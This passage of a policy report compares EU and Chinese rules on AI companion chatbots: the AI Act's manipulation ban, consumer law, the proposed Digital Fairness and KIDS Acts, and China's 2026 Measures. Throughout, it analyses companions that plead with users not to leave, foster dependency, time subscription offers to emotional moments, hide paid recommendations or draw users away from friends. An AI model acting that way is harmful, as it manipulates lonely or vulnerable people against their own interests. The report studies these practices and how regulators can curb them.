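Companies that break Article 5 face the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A medium-sized companion AI company with a turnover of €40 million could therefore be fined at most €2.8 million.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. When the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, published *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* in early 2026, no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

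One reason may be that enforcement is divided among many bodies. Each member state appoints its own enforcers, often several. FPF reports that Ireland's bill would split responsibility for the prohibited practices among the central bank, the workplace relations commission, the media regulator and the data protection commission. A user who believes a companion has manipulated them can complain to a national authority, but may first have to find out which one is responsible.

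EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the changes give a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the EU-level body that supervises general-purpose models. They also add two prohibitions to Article 5, which the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says target AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and neither deals with emotional pressure.

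### The duty to disclose that a companion is AI

Article 50 of the Act is much simpler. Providers must design chatbots to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, no later than their first interaction, unless this is already obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidance includes AI companions among its examples. FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

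A company can comply with this duty and still send all six messages, because none of them depends on the user believing that the companion is human. Someone who has talked to it for months knows it is an AI. The notice is more useful against chatbots that pose as people, but even then, one notice at the start may not help much if the chatbot later insists it is real, as Meta's "Big sis Billie" did. The European Commission accepts that a chatbot can deceive people despite a notice, and says Article 5 may still apply if its other elements are present.

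### Does the ban catch too little?

*Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025), a doctoral thesis in law, argues that EU lawmakers banned too few manipulative practices because they held mistaken beliefs about human rationality and free will. The requirement of an impaired "informed decision" illustrates the problem, since it assumes that a person would otherwise weigh the facts and choose. But people often act from habit, mood or politeness, like the participants in the farewell experiment who stayed to say a proper goodbye to the chatbot. It is difficult to identify an informed decision that the chatbot impaired in their case.

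The Commission's reading of the law partly allows for this. The Commission takes the ban to cover people who notice the influence but cannot resist it, and cites *Compass Banca*, a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. Besides, messages 2 and 3 would probably not meet the ban's harm requirement whatever view of human reasoning the law adopted, so that requirement probably limits the ban more than any assumption about rationality does.

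SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC criticise the ban's harm requirement, saying that it often excludes psychological harm. They want the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation even without physical harm. The first claim is too strong, since the Commission expressly includes psychological harm and says that it may build up unnoticed. The main difficulty is proving such harm, because an authority would have to separate the companion's effects from those of the loneliness or grief that brought the user to it.

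In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) argue that the Act is poorly suited to the timing, intent and relational character of the harms. The Commission has partly dealt with timing and intent by counting cumulative effects and not requiring human intent. The relational character is harder to address, because what Teo and colleagues call "emergent vulnerabilities" arise during the relationship itself. A healthy, employed 40-year-old may have no vulnerability that Article 5(1)(b) covers and still become easy to pressure after six months of nightly conversation.

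The same paper also gives a reason for caution about a wider ban. It reports that most documented interactions with companions are harmless, and that a companion needs some human-like qualities to work at all. Banning every emotional cue that increases attachment would effectively ban companion AI.

Defenders of a narrow ban can also point to the fines. The European Commission says the prohibitions should be narrow because violating them interferes most with other people's freedoms and leads to the highest fines. Practices that fall short of significant harm are still subject to other EU laws, including consumer law, which has no such threshold. This argument is persuasive as far as penalties are concerned, because a fine of 7% of worldwide turnover would be out of proportion to a message that delays someone's bedtime by a minute.

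But the argument works only if those other laws cover the harms that Article 5 misses, and consumer law deals mainly with commercial decisions. If a companion gradually turned a user against their friends without selling anything, the harm could be too small or too hard to prove for Article 5, and a consumer authority would first have to show that the case involved a commercial practice.

### Italy's case against Replika

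The best-known European action against a companion app began two years before the ban applied. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of Replika's users in Italy. The Garante warned that an app that acts on people's moods could increase the risks for children and emotionally fragile users. But it can only enforce data protection law, so it had to base its order on how Luka handled personal data and on the lack of age checks.

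The case ended in May 2025 with the €5 million fine. According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not verify ages properly. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka uses personal data to develop the model behind Replika.

None of these violations concerns what Replika says to an adult who wants to leave or cancel, so Luka could correct all three and still send all six messages. In their report, published after the fine, the clinic and BEUC credit Replika with strong guardrails but conclude from their own tests that it fosters dependency.

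The Article 5 ban did not yet exist when the Garante stepped in, so the outcome does not prove the ban useless. But it does show why data protection law was easier to use. The Garante could establish the violations from Luka's documents and sign-up process, without proving that anyone had changed their behaviour or suffered harm. Fines under data protection law can also be larger for a small company, because the limit is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, regardless of company size. Luka's €5 million fine is more than Article 5 would allow against a company with a turnover of €40 million.

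Data protection law could limit some kinds of influence indirectly, by restricting the information a companion uses. People tell companions about their health and sex lives, and companies generally need explicit consent to process this sensitive data. If a company used what someone had confided about an illness to time a subscription offer, an authority could ask whether the user had agreed to that use. The clinic and BEUC doubt that consent protects vulnerable users well. The approach also would not work against message 3, because a companion needs no personal information to write "I will be lonely if you leave."

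## European consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The AI Act bans manipulation only where significant harm results or is likely. European consumer law has no such condition, so an authority can use it against a practice that takes a few euros or, arguably, a few minutes from each customer. The main statute is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which every EU country has written into national law. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace it with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. Companies would have to let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use, apparently including some of the ways companions keep people talking.

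### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The directive applies to anything a trader does before, during or after a transaction that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. It also binds traders outside the EU that target EU consumers. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls the directive a "general safety net". An authority can rely on any of four grounds.

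| Ground | What the authority must show | Example from a companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist | The trader did something on the list | The app falsely claims to cure an illness |
| Misleading practice | False or deceptive information, or an important omission, such as a hidden commercial purpose | The companion recommends a brand and conceals the payment |
| Aggressive practice | Harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs freedom of choice | The companion threatens to reveal a secret unless the user renews |
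| General clause | Conduct below the standard of professional diligence that is likely to distort consumers' economic behaviour | The company picks farewell messages for how long they delay people (arguable) |

Unless a practice is on the blacklist, it is unfair only if it is also likely to affect a transactional decision, meaning a decision about buying, paying for, keeping or using a product. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission included decisions to continue using a service, for example by scrolling further down a feed. On that reading, someone who stays to hear "one more thing" from a companion has made a transactional decision. But the guidance does not bind the courts, and a company could argue that spending ten more minutes in a free app is not economic behaviour.

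Authorities normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, whom the directive describes as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Under the *Compass Banca* judgment, such a person may still have cognitive biases. If a practice foreseeably affects a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the authority instead considers an average member of that group, but loneliness is not among the listed causes of vulnerability. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asks lawmakers to redefine the average consumer to reflect how vulnerable anyone can be online.

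The directive's concept of undue influence comes closest to describing pressure from a companion. It means exploiting a position of power over consumers to pressure them in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A company arguably has such power if it stores months of a user's confidences and can change or delete the character the user is attached to. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the directive already prohibits designs that use personal data and behavioural weaknesses to lengthen sessions, either as undue influence or under the general clause. It focuses on content-sharing platforms, but the argument applies at least as well to a companion, because a companion has more information about the user.

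Under the existing blacklist, traders may never make the emotional plea that their job or livelihood will be in danger unless the consumer buys. The plea is unlawful even if it is true, and the authority does not have to prove that anyone gave in to it. Message 3, "I will be lonely if you leave", falls outside this item because it asks the user to stay, not to buy. A companion that wrote "They will shut me down unless you subscribe" would come much closer to the banned plea.

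### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online intermediaries, prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This rule would suit companion AI, but it applies only to online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so the rule doesn't cover most companion apps. Character.AI, where users publish characters for others to talk to, may be a platform for that part of its service, and Snapchat's My AI is part of a social network. Micro and small enterprises are also exempt.

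Even for platforms, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. If an authority reads the directive broadly enough to cover a companion's pleas for the user to stay, Article 25 would not apply to those pleas. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that lawmakers should clarify which law takes precedence.

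### The general ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit any trader from designing, organising or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every business with an online interface, not just platforms.

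Article 10 would certainly apply to a companion app's buttons, menus and payment screens. It is less certain that the chatbot's messages are also part of the "interface". A company could argue that the interface is the window and the messages are content inside it. An authority could reply that people use a chat app through conversation, and that the company "operates" the conversation by training and instructing the model. If courts accepted the company's view, Article 10 would cover an oversized "Keep chatting" button under a break reminder but not a chatbot's plea to stay. Authorities would have to address the plea under the general clause or the rule on addictive features.

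Two definitions in the proposal would help authorities act against a companion's pleas to stay. The first, in Article 3(3), would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a clarification of existing law, because the directive has come to be interpreted this way. It would still matter in court, because a company could no longer argue that delaying a user's departure is commercially irrelevant. The definition would also partly cover a companion that turns users against their friends without selling anything. If the isolation keeps users talking, an authority could point to their decision to continue using the service.

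The second definition, of vulnerability in Article 5(3), would refer to disability, age, credulity, or a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. A recent bereavement would probably qualify, though it would not under the AI Act's rule on vulnerable groups. Ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that exhaustion, distress and loneliness all change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can observe and adapt to these states.

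### The blacklist of ten designs

The proposal would also add ten deceptive designs to the blacklist. These designs would be unfair in all circumstances, so an authority would only have to prove that the company used them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, and Domínguez de Olazábal together name five of the ten.

| Blacklisted design | What it could look like in a companion app |
|---|---|
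| Fake notifications | An alert announces a message from the companion, but there is no message |
| Repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision | The user declines a subscription and the companion raises it again every evening |
| Deliberately complicated refusal | The user has to answer several questions from the character before the "No thanks" button appears |
| False claims of scarcity | "Only five places left" on a plan with no limit |
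| Pre-ticked extras | A voice package is already selected on the payment screen |

The item on repeated attempts is the most relevant to companions. It is clearly aimed at pop-ups that keep returning after the customer has said no. But if continuing to use an app is a transactional decision, so is leaving it, and a companion that answers "good night" with three pleas in a row is trying to reverse that decision. An authority could therefore argue that the list already bans repeated pleas to stay. A single plea would not count as repeated unless the authority included the same plea on successive evenings.

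Companies could easily get around other items, such as the one on fake notifications. A notification is fake if it reports something that did not happen, but a model can write an actual "I miss you" message in a second, and the user who opens the app will find the message they were notified about.

The Commission could add designs to the list through delegated acts, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block. At present only a new law can change the directive's blacklist. The power would suit a market where new forms of pressure can spread within months. For instance, after further experiments, the Commission could ban withholding an announcement from a user who has said goodbye. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over how far the power may go, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements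 of a law for the legislature, and an outright ban could well be essential. Sibony and colleagues, by contrast, want the Commission to be able to update the entire blacklist, not only the section on digital designs.

### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 of the proposal, on addictive design, bears most directly on engagement steering. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the term "addictive design" has never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. Services would have to let users disable features that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or that it could reasonably have foreseen would do so. As under the AI Act, a company could not defend a companion's plea just by saying that no employee wrote it.

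Domínguez de Olazábal's account of the published article lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions". Earlier press reports on a leaked draft described these AI interactions in more detail. According to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), an article in the newspaper Beijing Business Today, the draft covered AI systems that simulate personal relationships to encourage people to keep interacting, and gave users a right to turn those features off. The Commission could add further features by delegated act.

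A company could turn on streaks, notifications and a clingy character by default for every new adult user, as long as it also provided a way to turn them off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience.

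Defining what the switch must turn off is harder for a companion app than for a video feed, where autoplay is a separate function and the site still works without it. If "simulating a relationship" covered everything warm and personal in a companion, switching it off would leave Replika users with a generic chatbot, and hardly anyone would use the switch. The draft's reference to prolonging interaction supports a narrower reading, in which the switch affects only behaviour that uses the relationship to keep people talking. This reading would make the right far more useful, because users could keep a companion that remembers their day and asks about their mother but doesn't beg them to stay or send messages saying it misses them.

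Companies could probably build a switch that turns off pleas to stay. Flourish already operates without them, and the researchers in the four-week British trial could adjust how warm a model was. But a language model has no separate component that produces pleas, so a switch would make them rarer but might not stop them entirely. An authority would need a test with a numerical limit on pleas. It could turn them off, send the companion several hundred goodbyes, as De Freitas and his colleagues did in their audit, and count the replies that press the user to stay.

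The companion might also discourage people from using the switch. A reply such as "You want me to care less about you?" can make changing a setting feel disloyal. Article 29 would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the proposal's digital rules, and this kind of plea looks like an example. Under Article 5(4)(c), a breach of those rules would automatically be unfair, so the authority would not have to show that the plea changed anyone's mind.

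### Fines and enforcement

National authorities enforce the current directive, and their coordinated action across borders is slow. As a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act would apply directly in all 27 EU countries, which is legally required before the Commission can be allowed to enforce it. The Commission could then investigate "widespread infringements with a Union dimension" itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities jointly handle a cross-border case, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

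Under the current rules on cooperation between authorities, an infringement has a Union dimension if it affects at least two-thirds of the member states, together containing at least two-thirds of the EU's population. An infringement involving ChatGPT could easily meet that threshold, but one involving a companion app with most of its customers in three countries would not. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 million, a 6% fine would be €2.4 million, slightly less than the AI Act's limit for the same company.

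### The KIDS Act and dependency in minors

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of 17 September 2026 is much stricter for minors and would ban addictive features instead of offering a switch. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) examines in detail Article 14, the Act's rule written specifically for companions. It would prohibit AI companions and general chatbots that are accessible to minors from simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they would also be barred from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are micro or small enterprises, keep monitoring them afterwards.

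Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The draft Kids Act is less sweeping, because it would still allow relationships that are unlikely to create dependency. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) points out that the draft sets a minimum age for social media but not for AI companions.

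The same companion could therefore be unlawful for a 17-year-old but lawful for an 18-year-old if it has a switch, which the user may never find. Adults can choose risks that the law keeps from children, so some difference is reasonable. But the duties apply to any chatbot "accessible to minors", so a provider that doesn't check ages reliably would have to give everyone the restricted version, including the limits on memory. Adults who want a companion that remembers them would then have to prove their age.

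The draft's limits on memory show how hard it is to remove memory's risks while keeping its benefits. Memory makes a companion seem like someone who knows the user, which can deepen dependency. Roeingh notes that it also lets the system recall that a child mentioned suicide the night before, which is why the draft contains the safety exception. Roeingh adds that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable, relationship-like behaviour that the article is meant to limit.

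### How could anyone test for dependency?

Under Article 14, a provider would have to predict before release whether a design is likely to create dependency. Each message may look harmless, since any damage comes from months of them. Roeingh suggests some warning signs: the bot acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable, or draws the child away from other people.

A provider could test for these signs without human participants by simulating conversations that cover several weeks and recording how the model responds when the user says goodbye, mentions a friend or proposes to use the app less. Such tests are cheap, and authorities could repeat them. But they would not show whether people become dependent on the companion. An attentive companion that never pleads with users to stay might pass even if a lonely person ends up talking to no one else.

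Trials with people measure the outcome more directly but need many participants. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each of two groups to reliably detect an effect on dependency as small as the one in the four-week British trial. OpenAI could afford a trial of that size before a major release, but a start-up could not. Researchers would also have to justify giving children a product to find out whether they become dependent on it, so much of the evidence would have to come from adults.

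Usage records could show warning signs after release, such as chats that continue past 3 a.m. or users who delete the app and reinstall it within days. These records can't show what caused the pattern, because people who are already isolated may both talk more and find it harder to stop. Randomised comparisons solve this problem, and many companies already run them to see which version keeps users longest. A regulator could require these companies to ask participants in the same tests about sleep, friendships and failed attempts to cut down. This would cost relatively little and would show the company whether a version that lengthens sessions also harms people.

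Article 17 avoids most of these difficulties for adults because it does not require proof that a particular design creates dependency. It needs less proof because its remedy is weaker. If compulsive use is foreseeable, the company has to provide a switch, and the user decides whether to use it.

### The six messages under European consumer law

| | Message | Directive in force | Digital Fairness Act as proposed |
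|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break reminder | Lawful | Lawful, but buttons that steer users back into the chat could breach Article 10 |
| 2 | Withheld announcement | Misleading if there is nothing to tell, otherwise doubtful | Easier to challenge as manipulation, but the switch may not cover it |
| 3 | Plea of loneliness | Possibly undue influence on attached users | Users can probably switch it off, and repeated pleas may be on the blacklist |
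| 4 | Plea to subscribe to keep memories | Unlawful if false, possibly aggressive if it exploits a known misfortune | The same, with stricter rules for subscriptions |
| 5 | Secretly paid recommendation | Unlawful | Unlawful, and sometimes unlawful even with a label |
| 6 | "Why not call your sister tonight?" | Lawful | Lawful |

Message 2, the withheld announcement, again faces weaker limits than its effect warrants. It works through curiosity and doesn't clearly simulate a relationship, so a company could leave it on when a user disables relationship features. Authorities would then have to show under Article 10 or the general clause that it manipulates people. The farewell experiments would give them direct evidence of an effect on a decision the law protects, since staying would be defined as a transactional decision.

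Even if no authority ever brought a case, the proposal would let users who dislike the pleas of loneliness in message 3 turn them off and keep their companion. Today those users must either put up with the pleas or leave. Users who chose a possessive character on purpose could leave the setting unchanged.

The proposal would add less protection against message 4, the plea to subscribe. Stanciuc reports that free trials could not turn into paid plans without the user's active acceptance, that companies would have to send reminders before renewals, and that customers could cancel online in a few clicks. These rules would limit how long someone keeps paying for a subscription bought in an emotional moment, but they would not stop the companion from choosing that moment to make the offer. If the user had just mentioned a divorce and the company's system used it to time the offer, the authority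 could rely on an existing test for aggressive practices, which is whether the trader knowingly exploited a serious misfortune.

Message 5, the secretly paid recommendation, is already unlawful because it hides a commercial purpose. Article 12 of the proposal would also prohibit advertising, including to adults, based on profiling that uses sensitive data such as health information. If the companion recommends a tea because the user confided that they can't sleep, the company may be using health data to target an advertisement, and disclosing that the tea's maker pays it would not make that lawful. Since labels barely changed people's choices in the bookshop experiment, this prohibition could protect users more effectively than disclosure.

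Its limits are considerable, though. Information about a user's loneliness or a quarrel with a sister is not legally sensitive data unless it reveals something like a health condition or sexual orientation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the impact assessment's preferred option included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but that Article 12 does not.

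### Does the proposal leave too much to users?

Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes the blacklist but compares Article 17 to cookie banners, arguing that it makes people protect themselves against practices that companies deliberately design, test and profit from. European law required companies to ask for consent to tracking, but many made refusal tedious, and the resulting annoyance became an argument against the law. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the proposal for the Greens in the European Parliament, also expects a new "stupid cookie banner". The Social Democrat Katarina Barley wants the features off by default.

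Virkkunen replied that many adults like these features and gave the example of streaks for exercising or learning a language. The commissioner said users should have the choice and the option must be "very visible". Domínguez de Olazábal counters with the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted companies to ask users first. That figure is weak evidence of what the general public wants, because people choose whether to answer such consultations and the percentage excludes those who opposed any action.

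The best default for companion AI may depend on the product. Someone who installs Replika has already asked for a simulated relationship, so a screen to confirm that would add nothing. They have not asked for pleas to keep chatting at bedtime, and turning those off by default would remove little that they came for. Someone who opens ChatGPT for help with a tax form has asked for neither the relationship nor the pleas. A single default for "AI that simulates a relationship" is therefore too crude, and Parliament could improve the article by treating the relationship separately from the tactics that prolong it.

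Domínguez de Olazábal also objects on legal grounds that the relationship between Article 17 and the general bans is unclear. A company might therefore argue that a manipulative feature is acceptable because the user could have turned it off. One sentence stating that the off switch is no defence would settle the question. DSA Observatory would go much further by blacklisting addictive design for users of all ages and making companies prove that their designs do not exploit vulnerable people.

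### Is there enough evidence of addiction?

Patrick Grady, head of European technology policy at ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, criticises the proposal and calls addictive design a "made-up category" (ITIF, 2026). He says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. He argues that if "compulsive" or "excessive" use is enough to make a design addictive, books and television could also qualify.

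Grady is right that the word "addictive" is stronger than the research supports, since none of the experiments on companions diagnosed anyone with an addiction. But consumer law does not usually require a diagnosis. A false countdown clock is unlawful because it distorts shoppers' decisions, whether or not it makes them ill. The farewell experiments provide evidence of similar distortion by companions, and a switch for the features would take nothing away from users who like them.

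The complaint about vagueness is stronger. The proposal does not explain what makes use excessive, and a novel may also keep someone up until three in the morning. One possible distinction is that a novel doesn't detect when its reader is about to stop and then offer a reason to continue. If the article covered only features that respond to a user's attempt to leave or to use the service less, companies would know much better what they had to provide, though endless scrolling might then fall outside it.

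### Overlap, costs and the next steps

Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission during its consultation that existing EU law addresses these harms, according to the European Policy Centre commentary *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The trade association CCIA Europe has also objected to overlapping rules. The objection has some merit, since academic lawyers have argued that the present directive already prohibits addictive design. But authorities have little confidence to bring cases under a prohibition that depends on a contested reading of "undue influence", and Domínguez de Olazábal points out that dark patterns have kept spreading under the directive. The overlap is also smaller for companion apps than for the companies that made the argument, because Article 25 of the Digital Services Act applies to TikTok but probably not to Replika.

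The Commission estimates that the proposal would save consumers €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, according to 张. It puts the annual benefit at €13.7 billion, including the value of lost time, and the annual recurring costs to businesses at €678 million. If the two benefit figures are otherwise comparable, lost time accounts for roughly €5 billion to €6 billion of the annual benefit.

Those estimates cover the whole proposal, including subscription traps and video games, so almost nothing about companion AI can be inferred from them. The time estimate is also the least certain, because it depends on how much of their extra time online people regret and how many would use an off switch. If few people used the switch, companies would still pay to build it, but users would go on losing most of that time.

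Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on either proposal, and both institutions can change the default in Article 17 or the list of features it covers. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a law that requires so many companies to redesign their interfaces. Until then, the 2005 directive is the only consumer law that authorities can use against a companion's pleas.

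## China's rules on emotional interaction services

China has had rules for relationship chatbots since 15 July 2026, while European lawmakers are still negotiating. The Chinese rules protect adults as well as minors. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April, together with the agencies for economic planning, industry, policing and market regulation. The final text is milder in several places than the draft the CAC published on 27 December 2025, but stricter about how companies treat users who want to leave. A company may not keep these users from leaving by continuing the conversation, as the pleas in the farewell experiments did.

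### Which services the Measures cover

The Measures apply to AI services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to offer the Chinese public "ongoing emotional interaction" (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants, educational services and research tools are exempt only if they involve no such interaction.

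The draft did not include the word "ongoing" and covered any "emotional interactions" with humans, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that this could have included almost every public chatbot. They expected the CAC to narrow the scope, because strict duties for all chatbots would have made it harder for Chinese companies to compete in AI.

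Lawyers at the firm Han Kun now treat continuity as the key test of whether the Measures apply. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write that the Measures cover long-term companionship but not a single exchange with a customer service bot. The Measures do not specify how many conversations make an interaction ongoing, and they do not define "emotional". Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing to count a dialogue as emotional if it meets two of three criteria: the system detects the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style". A general assistant that noticed distress and answered warmly would often meet two of these criteria.

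The Measures protect only the public within China, and according to Latham & Watkins, the rules are unlikely to bind providers abroad. A Chinese company can also export an AI companion that it could not legally offer in China.

### What changed between December and April

City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) gives all 32 articles of the final text, which makes a comparison with the draft possible.

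| Subject | December draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | No inducing "unreasonable decisions" through algorithms, deception or "emotional traps" | No inducing such decisions through "emotional manipulation or other means" if they harm the user's rights and interests |
| Dependency | Companies may not make it a design objective | Companies may not make it a service goal, and may not induce it at the expense of real relationships |
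| Long use | After two hours, a prompt to suspend use | Every two hours, a prompt to watch the time |
| Leaving | Companionship services may not obstruct it | No covered service may obstruct it, including by continuing the interaction |
| Suicide risk | A human takes over the conversation | The company provides help and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Security assessment | Covers compliance with most of the rules | Covers a shorter list of topics |
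| Penalties | Warnings, orders and suspension | The same, plus fines |

Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the final rules would also loosen the draft's limits on training data. The draft required companies to get a user's separate consent before training models on any of the user's conversations. Companies in China normally train on chats unless the user opts out, so they would have lost much of their best data. The final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information. MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026) describes the result as a "prudent and inclusive" framework meant to balance innovation with control of risks. Concern for the industry is therefore the most likely reason for the softer provisions, but it doesn't explain why the rule on leaving became stricter.

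### Manipulation and dependency

The ban on manipulated decisions is broader than the European Union's in one respect, because the harm does not have to be significant. 段 and colleagues read it as covering improper steering of purchases and investments. But the Measures don't define "unreasonable", so the authorities must decide which decisions qualify. The final version no longer names deception as a method and drops the draft's separate ban on "false promises" that seriously affect users' behaviour, though the phrase "other means" may be wide enough to include both.

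The direct ban on inducing dependency is new. It targets companies that cater to users excessively, which would include chatbots that agree with everything a user says. In most translations, a violation also requires damage to the user's real relationships, which would be as hard to prove as harm is under the European ban. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute for AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that there is no quantified standard for when an AI is inducing addiction. Companies therefore also have to guess what counts as a violation.

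Article 10 avoids the problem of proving harm by regulating companies' aims. Companies may not set out to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction, whether or not anyone is harmed. The draft used the term "design objectives", while the final text refers to service goals. This could be broader, since a sales team can have goals that no designer wrote down. To enforce the article, the CAC would need evidence of what the company was trying to achieve. A target for average session length would be some evidence of a prohibited aim, but the company could say it was using session length to measure satisfaction.

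### Leaving and long sessions

Article 19 requires companies to provide a convenient way to exit. When a user asks to leave by button, voice command or typed keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and, in Latham & Watkins' summary, "must not obstruct exit through continued interaction". A violation doesn't require proof that the user was harmed, deceived or delayed for long.

The weak point is that the Measures don't list which phrases count as asking to leave. A company could recognise only a command such as "exit" and let its companion answer "I think I'll log off now" with a plea to stay, which would defeat the purpose of the article. It is also unclear how much a companion may say after a user asks to leave. A short "Good night" hardly obstructs anyone, and a reminder about tomorrow's dentist appointment probably doesn't either. The CAC could settle the matter with a technical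 standard. Singer and Sheehan report that the national cybersecurity standards committee had already called for submissions on an accompanying standard while the draft was under revision.

Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describe the two-hour reminder for long sessions as a measure for users who show signs of dependence. In City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, the reminder is in a separate sentence and applies to everyone. Users who seem dependent must also get a conspicuous notice that the content comes from an AI. The draft would also have required this notice at first use and at every new login.

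The company may give the two-hour reminder in a pop-up window or in the conversation itself, so the companion can deliver it in character. The reminder only has to draw attention to the time, not suggest a break.

### Crises and emergency contacts

If a user shows extreme emotions, the companion must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly shows a risk of suicide or self-harm, or is facing or has suffered a major financial loss, the company must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

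The draft required a human to take over when a user raised suicide. Singer and Sheehan called this logistically complicated and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final text drops this requirement but applies the one on emergency contacts more widely. Under the draft, only minors and older people had to name a contact at registration. Now companies must ask users in general for details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact.

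The draft also required companies to assess every user's emotions and degree of dependency. The final text refers more loosely to identifying safety risks, and several duties begin only when the company discovers a problem. This could benefit companies that don't look hard for problems, although Article 10 still requires them to be able to warn users about excessive dependence.

The final rules give older adults somewhat more freedom than the draft did. The draft would have barred AI companions from imitating an older user's relatives, but the final text calls only for clear risk warnings, guidance on healthy use and prompt answers to requests for help. The ban on virtual relatives and partners now applies to minors.

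### Security assessments and fines

A company must assess its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a companion, adds related functions or makes a major technical change. It must do the same when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The report covers training data, crisis handling, complaints, users' ages and time spent in the app. Provincial regulators review these reports every year and can inspect a company that has not done its assessment properly.

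No item on the list covers how the companion responds to a goodbye or when it offers a subscription. A regulator would therefore learn how long people use the service but not necessarily what keeps them using it. The draft came closer to covering these points, because it required companies to report on how they carried out the articles on design aims, reminders and exits.

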